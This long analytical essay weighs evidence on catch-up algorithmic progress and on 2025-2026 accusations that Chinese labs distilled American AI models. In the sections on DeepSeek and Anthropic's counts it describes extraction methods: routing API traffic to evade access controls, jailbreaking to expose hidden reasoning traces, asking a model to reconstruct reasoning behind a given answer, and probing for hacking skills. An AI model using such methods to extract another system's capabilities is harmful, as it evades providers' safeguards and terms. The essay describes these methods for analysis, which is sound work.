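The leading American companies also copy, and they have more to read than their followers do because Chinese developers publish far more about their methods. Chan told the committee that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress and that Chinese developers are making genuine innovations, such as a Moonshot attention design that handles up to a million tokens. American companies can read about those innovations. Leaders may therefore learn more from followers' publications than followers learn from theirs, and followers may have to rely mainly on rumour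 and staff moves to learn the leaders' secrets.

The transformer may benefit developers with more compute far more than those with less. Epoch AI describes experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared the modern transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same loss at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, although that is about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. If other methods behave like this, a follower with less compute gains less than the leader even from a perfect copy.

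### How fast old capabilities get cheaper

Catch-up progress is the rate of decline in the training compute needed to match an existing capability. If a model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and a year later someone matches it with 10^25, catch-up progress was sixfold over that year. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the best model anyone could train with a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster because a follower has a proven target and can use existing models to write its training data. It is also easier to measure, since researchers can compare models that exist. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well an old method would have worked at a scale nobody tried.

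*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by a group at Epoch AI, covers models from 2012 to 2023 and considers only pretraining. It starts from a scaling law like the one that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, with N parameters and D training tokens. It then treats better methods as if they made both numbers larger than they really were:

effective N = N × exp(α′ × years), effective D = D × exp(β′ × years)

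Here α′ and β′ are yearly rates of improvement. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls each year by a factor of exp(α′ + β′). The central estimate is a factor of 3, so the two rates add up to about 1.1. Epoch AI later gave a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different measure of performance. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. They then related capability to training compute F:

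C = k × ln F + b

The number k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparisons of different-sized models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, where the training method stayed the same, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

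The result depends heavily on k, which comes from just twelve models. Ho and colleagues get a factor of 4 using only Llama 2 and 20 using only Llama 3.1. Across the model families, the factor ranges from 1 to 50.

Scher (2025) reports much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025. He used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. He fitted a line through those models to estimate how much the compute needed to reach that level fell each year. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted more was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

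| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Months for compute to halve | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 7.6 | 2012 to 2023, pretraining only |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 4.6 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Scher, median | 16 times | 3 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Scher, weighted average | 57 times | 2 | 2023 to 2025 |

Scher's own best guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI reviewed all these studies and estimated about 10-fold, with an interval of 2 to 50.

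### Why the estimates differ

The lowest figure, 3, leaves out post-training, where much of the recent progress happened. Part of the gap between it and the other estimates therefore reflects a real change in how developers improve models. The lowest figure also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

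Ho and colleagues also tried a direct method much like Scher's and got a median of 10-fold, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold. They put it in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. Scher thinks it deserves more weight because it uses more than the twelve models behind their main estimate. The direct method needs fewer assumptions, but a few unusual models can strongly affect the estimated trend.

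At index level 45, for example, Scher's line shows compute falling 30,000-fold in a year. Without that level, his weighted average would fall from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The method also picks the model with the lowest estimated compute at each point, so models whose compute is underestimated are especially likely to end up on the line.

One critic in the comments blamed the high result on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, two models that many people think used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods. Scher removed both and got 44-fold for the weighted average and still 16-fold for the median, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the method overstated catch-up progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, but forecast that it would show about 13-fold over the next year, not far from Scher's 20.

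Reasoning models make the comparison harder. Scher checked his trend against two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The older one, Qwen2.5-72B, took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10^23, an eleventh as much, and scored higher. But it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimates that the tests cost $38 to run on the newer model and $3.40 on the older one. Without reasoning, the base versions of the two models were about equally capable. The smaller model matched the larger one with far less training, but needed more computation per answer to beat it. That trade would be much less attractive to a developer with little compute and many users.

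Estimates based on prices are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues of the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they estimated an improvement of about threefold a year. Prices include the cost of the extra tokens that reasoning models write, so this estimate avoids the problem in Scher's comparison, but it measures the cost of running a model, not of training it.

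### Whether distillation is already counted

Scher deliberately kept distilled models in his data. He argues that a follower can use existing models to help train new ones, so a measure of catch-up should include that help. His 16-fold and 57-fold figures therefore include both the benefits of copying other developers' methods and whatever distillation contributed.

Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled. Some distilled models probably remained, possibly including OpenAI's o3, because developers often don't say whether a model is distilled. Adding the known ones back lowered their estimate from 6-fold to about 5-fold, well within the margin of error. Counting distilled models therefore doesn't explain why Scher's figures are so much higher, although neither study can show how much distillation contributed to its result.

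None of these estimates includes the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's BERT with about 3 per cent of its training compute. But someone had to train BERT first, and the two models together took about 103 per cent of BERT's compute. A follower that gets the teacher's outputs cheaply does save compute, but that doesn't mean that anyone could have reached the same capability from scratch with 3 per cent of the compute.

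The catch-up rate already includes savings from distillation, so a follower can't multiply it by the several-fold saving that Epoch AI attributes to distillation. On Scher's estimate, a developer could match last year's best model with a twentieth of the compute, partly through distillation. If the model's owner cut off access to its outputs, the developer should expect to need more than a twentieth.

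## The accusations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the fast follower most often accused of owing its success to another company's outputs. OpenAI has said since January 2025 that it has signs that DeepSeek distilled its models, while DeepSeek denies that R1 learned from OpenAI's reasoning. Neither company has published the records that could settle the dispute.

### From R1's release to OpenAI's letter

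Rumours of distillation began when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, according to Nolan (2025) in Fortune's *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, claiming that it rivalled leading American models at a fraction of the cost. On 27 January, technology stocks lost almost $1 trillion in value.

The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models, but he did not describe it. OpenAI was more cautious, saying it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share information as it learned more. It declined to give Nolan details, but said it had worked with Microsoft to identify attempts at distillation and had closed the accounts involved.

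On 29 January, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) added the most specific claim so far. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in the autumn of 2024 that individuals they believed might be linked to DeepSeek were taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. The sources said the activity could have broken OpenAI's terms of service or been a way around its limits on how much data a customer can obtain. Microsoft declined to comment.

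On 16 April, the US House Select Committee on China said in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to create its model. The committee also found that DeepSeek appeared to rely on advanced Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that American rules barred from export to China. Both findings can be true, but a company with that many chips has less need to distill another company's model.

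DeepSeek answered the accusations on 17 September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from the web and would have taken in any AI-written text already there.

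OpenAI renewed its accusation in a letter to the Select Committee dated 12 February 2026. *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, a Reuters report carried by The News, quotes OpenAI as saying it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" getting around its access restrictions through third-party routers, which pass requests on and hide where they came from. OpenAI also claimed to "know" that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. Taipei Times (2026), carrying Bloomberg's account of the letter, attributes the claim about the routers to an internal review at OpenAI. DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

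Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* also quotes a broader claim from the letter. OpenAI wrote that over the previous year "Chinese actors" had moved beyond extracting reasoning traces to multi-stage pipelines that combined synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and "reinforcement-style preference optimisation". The last phrase probably means having a strong model judge which of two answers is better and training the student model to write more answers like the better one. OpenAI did not attribute these pipelines to DeepSeek by name.

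John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, treated the original question as settled in his response. He said Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". The table shows how much of the evidence was public by then.

| Date | Claim | Public evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI has signs that DeepSeek distilled its models | A short statement, and Microsoft's observations as unnamed people described them | The accounts, the amount of data and the link to DeepSeek |
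| April 2025 | The Select Committee finds unlawful distillation "highly likely" | The committee's conclusion, which drew on testimony from OpenAI | The records behind OpenAI's testimony |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek did not train R1 on OpenAI's reasoning examples | R1's parameters, an account of its training and the exchanges with referees | The training data |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek's staff evaded OpenAI's controls to collect outputs | A description of the methods | The accounts, the token counts and what DeepSeek did with the outputs |

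The accusations are less independent of one another than they look. The committee's report cited testimony from OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). A year later, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, quoted the report's phrase "highly likely" in testimony to the same committee. He added that independent reporting had corroborated the finding, but the reporting of January 2025 relied on Sacks, OpenAI and people close to the two companies' inquiry.

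OpenAI was also accused of double standards. Computer Weekly noted that the company is defending 12 copyright cases in New York over the material it used to train its models. The magazine asked OpenAI, Google and Anthropic how their conduct differed from that of the Chinese companies, but none had replied by publication. The comparison affects how much sympathy OpenAI deserves, but not whether the accusations against DeepSeek are true.

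### Whether DeepSeek's staff collected outputs

The distillation claim is the best-supported part of the case against DeepSeek. Microsoft and OpenAI both reported the activity, and Anthropic later described something similar on its own platform. Toner (2026) testified to the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary that there was strong evidence that Chinese AI companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Toner runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. DeepSeek's statements to *Nature* covered how it trained R1 but left open whether its staff had used OpenAI's models.

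The published descriptions also fit more innocent uses. OpenAI does not sell its services in China, so a DeepSeek employee would need a router even to compare GPT's answers with those of DeepSeek's own model, as developers routinely do before a release. Writing code to collect the answers is also the normal way to use an API. OpenAI says the purpose was distillation, but it has not explained how it knows.

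The amount of data collected would help distinguish testing from distillation. A developer that tested a rival on 50,000 benchmark questions, with answers of 1,000 tokens each, would collect 50 million tokens. R1's fine-tuning set was about 86 times as large. OpenAI has a good reason to keep its detection methods secret, since publishing them would help people evade them, but a token count and a range of dates would reveal little about those methods.

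Most of the activity in OpenAI's letter seems to have come too late to affect R1, because the letter described how distillation had developed over the past year, when R1 was already public. Only the activity Microsoft observed in autumn 2024 clearly came early enough. Even then, DeepSeek would have had only the ten weeks between o1's announcement and its own preview of R1 to collect o1's outputs and train on them.

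### Whether the outputs entered training

DeepSeek's denials are narrow. The company told the referees that R1 had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a separate statement about pretraining, in which DeepSeek said that V3's base model learned only from plain web pages and e-books, although some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek conceded that the base model might have acquired knowledge from other powerful models in this way, but said it had not intentionally included OpenAI's text in the "cooldown" phase, the last part of pretraining.

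Neither statement covers the supervised fine-tuning that turned the base model into the V3 chatbot. They also don't rule out that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to clean data or grade answers. DeepSeek says it licenses datasets from other companies, whose staff could have written some of the material with ChatGPT without telling DeepSeek.

DeepSeek could easily have trained on more AI-written text by accident than through a deliberate distillation campaign. V3's pretraining text contained 14.8 trillion tokens. If AI models had written only one in a thousand of them, that would be 14.8 billion tokens, more than three times as many as in R1's whole fine-tuning set. Most of this text would have been worse training material than answers a distiller had requested and checked, but it would still have left traces in how the model writes.

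### Inferring a model's teacher from its text

A model trained on another model's outputs picks up that model's habits along with its skills. In the imitation experiments of 2023, a model trained on ChatGPT's answers used lists about as often as ChatGPT did. Outsiders can't see DeepSeek's training data, so some looked for habits like this in its models' writing.

The simplest clue is that V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, as users found soon after its release. This is weak evidence, because a language model's only information about its origins comes from its training text. The web is full of ChatGPT transcripts, so a model will tend to answer "Who are you?" with "I am ChatGPT" unless its developer trains it to say something else. Stock phrases are weak evidence for the same reason. A refusal that begins "As an AI language model" could come from a distilled dataset or from one of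 the many web pages where people have pasted such replies.

Statistical comparisons use many words at once. The analyst gives the same prompts to a range of models and lists the words and phrases that each one uses far more often than human writers do. The similarity of two models is then

overlap = phrases on both lists ÷ phrases on at least one list

Software pairs the two most similar models, then joins pairs and single models into larger groups until all the models belong to one family tree, like the trees biologists draw from DNA. In the invented example below, each model has a list of 100 phrases.

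| Model | Phrases shared with an OpenAI model | Overlap | Phrases shared with a Gemini model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version of R1 | 40 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Updated R1 | 15 | 0.08 | 35 | 0.21 |

The first version would appear on OpenAI's branch of the tree and the updated one on Google's. Some developers reported such a shift after DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, and concluded that the company had replaced OpenAI's outputs with Gemini's. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on China, repeats the claim that DeepSeek took from Gemini.

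A change in style between two versions released a few months apart is better evidence of distillation than a single resemblance, because the style of text on the web doesn't change that fast. DeepSeek also had a possible motive for using Gemini. Google at first let users read Gemini's reasoning, which OpenAI never did with o1, so Gemini would have been easier to distill.

The overlap in phrasing is still weak proof. A family tree places every model next to some other model, whether or not either learned from the other. The overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models influenced the other. It also can't distinguish direct copying from indirect copying, for example through a licensed dataset or an open-weight model that someone else had trained on Gemini's text. And a developer that wanted to hide which model it had distilled could filter out the most recognisable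 phrases before training.

A resemblance to OpenAI's models is weak evidence of distillation, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 90 per cent of models trained on OpenAI's outputs write like OpenAI's models, and that 30 per cent of other models do too, because of the web text they were trained on. An analyst who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models should raise that to 75 per cent on seeing the resemblance (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). If 60 per cent of other models wrote like OpenAI's, the analyst should raise it only to 60 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates, and the second has presumably risen as AI-written text has spread.

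The newer methods OpenAI described would be even harder to detect this way, because grades and cleaned data carry little of the teacher's style.

OpenAI could run a stronger test if it kept the responses it sent to the suspicious accounts. Because R1's parameters are public, anyone can calculate the probability that R1 assigns to any text. If R1 assigned clearly higher probabilities to those responses than to similar ones that OpenAI had sent to other customers, it was probably trained on them. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

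### Whether the outputs explain R1's ability

R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek did not need the reasoning of OpenAI's models. It learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 86.7 per cent on the AIME contest when DeepSeek took its most common answer from a set of attempts. OpenAI's outputs could have reached R1-Zero only through the base model's pretraining text or the practice problems.

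OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning, although Nolan suggests that the responses customers did see might have been enough to help train a rival. To copy the full traces, DeepSeek would have had to trick the model into revealing them, and Interconnects describes OpenAI's accusation as one of stealing reasoning traces by "jailbreaking" the API. OpenAI has not published any of the traces it thinks DeepSeek obtained or said how many there were. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, which would be surprising in a model trained on polished English summaries.

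Outside examples could more easily have entered R1's training in the later stages that turned the R1-Zero recipe into R1. Those stages greatly improved instruction following and chat, but barely changed the model's math score and slightly lowered its science score. If DeepSeek did use OpenAI's answers there, they would help explain why R1 is pleasant to use, but very little of its skill at contest math or science.

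DeepSeek's published account attributes much of this polish to its own V3 model. V3 rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning and judged which of two answers was more helpful, producing 66,000 comparisons for training a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and that DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. If V3's chat training had included ChatGPT's answers, some of ChatGPT's preferences could have reached R1 through these judgments, even if nobody copied OpenAI's text into R1's training data.

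R1-Zero's value as evidence depends on trusting DeepSeek. Outsiders can test the finished models, but they can't rerun the original training or inspect the data. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told the journal's news reporter that he could not be completely sure R1 had seen no OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the recipe had shown it was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun, an Ohio State University researcher, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Another computer scientist, Subbarao Kambhampati, said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" by going through peer review, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

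Replications have not settled how much R1-Zero's results depended on AI-written text in its base model's training data. A base model trained on AI-written solutions from the web may solve more problems before reinforcement learning begins, and so have more successes to learn from. Any base model trained on recent web text shares that advantage. Repeating R1-Zero's training on a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would show how much it matters.

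Distillation explains DeepSeek's low costs even less well. FDD argues that the alleged distillation contradicts DeepSeek's reported training costs, because the company may have relied on other companies' models instead of its own hardware. But most of the chip time DeepSeek reported went into pretraining V3. At $10 per million tokens, buying all of V3's pretraining text from an API would have cost $148 million, more than 25 times what DeepSeek reported spending on the final run. DeepSeek might have used answers bought from other companies' models to choose or improve its pretraining data, but it still would have had to do the pretraining itself.

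Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions and concludes that engineering alone did not produce China's apparent efficiency gains. But it accepts that outsiders can't easily measure how much capability a given campaign adds. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers can follow American ones so quickly.

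### The 150,000 exchanges with Claude

On 23 February 2026, eleven days after OpenAI's letter, Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, less than 1 per cent of the 16 million it attributed to three Chinese companies. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek sought reasoning on a variety of tasks, grades based on rubrics, and, for politically sensitive questions, replies that would satisfy Chinese censors.

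Anthropic described one technique that gets around hidden reasoning. It says DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind that answer and write it out step by step. Claude's plausible reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that first produced the answer, but a student model can still learn from it. Anthropic also says it used metadata from the requests to trace the accounts to particular researchers. That is a more specific link to DeepSeek's staff than OpenAI has described, although neither company has published its data.

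For a developer of DeepSeek's size, 150,000 exchanges is a small number. R1's fine-tuning set contained more than five times as many examples. If DeepSeek had used Claude to grade attempts during reinforcement learning, one grade per exchange would have covered fewer than 300 of R1-Zero's 10,400 updates. At Claude Opus 4.6's list price, and with Lambert's assumptions about the length of each exchange, they would have cost at most about $94,000. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that 150,000 samples "is only scratching the surface" and would have a negligible effect on V4, the model that DeepSeek was then preparing. He guessed that a small team had done the work without much of the company knowing.

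Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected on its own models, so DeepSeek could have made more through other accounts or other companies' models. A small dataset can also teach a narrow skill. s1 used 1,000 examples, so 150,000 exchanges might have been plenty for rubric grading or for replies on sensitive subjects. But to match the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, DeepSeek would have needed to hide almost 99% of its exchanges from the same detection system that caught MiniMax.

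## Claims against other Chinese developers in 2026

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation in February 2026, and by September it had accused seven. Over the same months, the White House, three American security agencies and OpenAI also made accusations. The accusers have published a lot about how much text Chinese developers collected from American models, but much less about how much that text improved the models trained on it.

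### What Anthropic counted

In February, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, about four fifths of them by MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers four more developers and has new counts for DeepSeek and Moonshot. Every count in the table is a minimum, and each daily average is a September count divided by the number of days it covers.

| Developer | February count | September count | Period of September count | Average per day | What Anthropic says the developer wanted |
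|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Reasoning traces, mainly for agentic work, software engineering and long tasks |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision and reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Reasoning, grading and answers acceptable to Chinese censors |
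| Zhipu | | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Cleaning and grading of training data, then hacking skills |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Cleaned-up coding sessions and grading |
| MiniMax | 13 million | | | | Agentic coding and tool use |

Anthropic gave no count for the seventh developer, SenseTime.

The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged more than three times as many exchanges per day. At that rate, DeepSeek would have passed its February total in about four hours. Lambert may still have been right that 150,000 exchanges would do almost nothing for V4. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had released V4 by the end of April, so the July exchanges could only have helped a later model.

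Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June, citing 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, gives this figure. The September count of 151 million includes some of the same exchanges, so the two counts can't be added. If both are complete, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, at about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either Alibaba collected much faster over the summer or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed in June.

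An exchange is also not necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments and research model designs, as well as to collect reasoning. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. If so, part of each company's total came from answering customers' requests. Anthropic did not publish token counts, so the value of this text as training data is very uncertain.

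Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training, and could follow the campaign from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Few other customers would move that much work in a day without testing first, so the speed suggests a system built to collect text from whichever model is best. Anthropic was probably better placed than anyone outside MiniMax to judge what the text had contributed to MiniMax's model, but it has published no such analysis.

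The newsletter Interconnected, which is separate from Interconnects, argued that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they are short of good data. Its writer, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, said that China has no developed industry selling expert-written examples, and that independent laboratories lack the data that companies like Alibaba and Xiaomi can take from their other businesses. The September report weakens part of this argument, because Alibaba has by far the highest count and Xiaomi is also listed. But data from shopping or phones is probably a poor substitute for worked programming problems, so a shortage of such problems could still explain why large companies distil.

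### The American government's claims

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing foreign entities, "principally based in China", of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported his claim that these campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He accepted that the results do not replicate the full capabilities of American AI, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He argued that developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their own models.

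The memorandum promised that the government would share information with American developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices, and explore ways to hold those responsible to account. Uren thought these steps reasonable but too similar to those that had failed to stop earlier Chinese theft of intellectual property. He was disappointed that Kratsios had left out chip export controls, which he considers Washington's most effective tool.

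The government's claims were much stronger by September. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as writing that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that the agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, but according to CyberScoop they describe its role as tacit encouragement, not direction.

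The public evidence supports the word "core" only for post-training, if at all. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba pretrain their own models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion tokens from American models would be a small addition. But by Anthropic's count, Alibaba's exchanges alone would total about 150 billion tokens even if they averaged only 1,000 tokens each. The agencies may have used "billions" loosely or counted something narrower.

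The advisory also conflicts with DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1. According to CyberScoop, the agencies say DeepSeek generated training data for its "R1 and R3 models" from four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT and Grok 4. DeepSeek has not released an R3, so "R3" is probably an error for V3. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, six months after R1, so at least part of the list must refer to later models. The list would be more informative if it showed which outputs went into which model, and when.

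The advisory's list covers models from four competitors, so no single company could have compiled it from its own records. The agencies may have their own intelligence, or they may have pooled what the companies told them. If they mostly relied on the companies, the advisory is less independent of the companies' claims than it appears.

### Moonshot, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot faces the most specific claim of the year. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That month Kratsios said Moonshot had tried to take proprietary functions from Fable, according to Defense One. The September advisory listed Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly distilled for its K2 and K3 models.

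Five weeks is too short for Fable to have shaped most of K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Information. That is about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3, whose final pretraining run took 55 days. Moonshot must have designed K3 and done most of its pretraining before Fable went on sale, so Fable's answers could have affected only the later stages.

Those later stages can absorb new data quickly. At the average rate Anthropic reported for Moonshot, the company could have collected 800,000 exchanges, as many as there are examples in R1's fine-tuning set, in just over three days. Moonshot's total of active parameters is not known here, but suppose K3 activates the same share of its parameters for each token as V3 does, or about 154 billion. Fine-tuning it on 100 billion tokens would then take

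6 × 154 billion × 100 billion = 9.2 × 10^22 FLOP

which is about 100,000 H800 hours at 25 per cent utilisation, or two days on 2,000 chips. Reinforcement learning takes longer, and MiniMax needed three weeks of it for M1. Moonshot could probably have fitted in a round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers, with little time for reinforcement learning afterwards.

A distiller probably had less than five weeks to use Fable, because American export controls cut off customers' access until the end of June. That left about 16 days in July, plus any days in June before the controls began. Fable's filters would also have kept a distiller from learning much about hacking.

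Little public evidence supports the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable. Anthropic's September report, which covers activity up to August, attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot but describes it collecting reasoning mainly from Opus. The report says only one distillation case involved a model of Fable's or Mythos's class, and the only such case it describes is Zhipu's attempt to learn Fable's hacking skills, which Zhipu abandoned because the safeguards made the answers worse. The government may have seen records that Anthropic left out.

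Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture and denied using distillation to achieve them, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A better architecture wouldn't rule out distillation, since architecture mainly affects pretraining and distillation mainly affects later training.

K3's results are mixed. It ranked first on Arena's coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenged the idea that Chinese laboratories advance just by distilling American models. A model that outperforms the one it was supposedly distilled from probably gained some of its ability elsewhere. But Arena relies on users' votes, which can reward presentation as well as skill. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines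 more than 50 benchmarks, K3 scored 158 and Fable 5 scored 163, according to SCSP, and K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. Moonshot has published K3's parameters, so Anthropic could test K3 against Fable's replies, as OpenAI could test R1.

Ruberry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September. VOA reports more narrowly that OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. This partly supports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot sought reasoning traces, but it has no bearing on whether Moonshot used Fable.

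### What Reuters and SCSP reviewed

Most of the accusations depend on records that only the accusers hold. Reuters instead reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents for a November article, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

Some researchers had described their methods openly. In November 2024 a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a smaller OpenAI model. It used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan, a food-delivery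 company, reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems.

These papers are better evidence than a count of exchanges that Chinese developers train on American outputs, because the researchers say so, but they are weaker evidence about leading models. The Shanghai dataset was tiny, and GPT-4o was far from the best model available by 2026. Companies also have little reason to publish what went into their flagship models. Reuters gave examples rather than a count of how many of the 300 documents describe training on American outputs. The Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models.

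SCSP's October report relies on Anthropic's figures. Its total of at least 44.8 million exchanges combines the February and June disclosures and leaves out Anthropic's much larger September counts. SCSP notes that these are Anthropic's own allegations, that nobody has independently verified them, and that they cover different periods.

SCSP also compares the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index, using approximate values from a chart. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. SCSP warns that this convergence does not show what caused it, and it credits Chinese developers with genuine engineering gains. The gap was smallest within a few months of the date from which the agencies trace the campaigns, and it widened over most of the following year, when the campaigns were supposedly continuing. That timing doesn't fit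 a simple account in which distillation closed the gap. Distillation could still have had a large effect if American progress outpaced its benefits.

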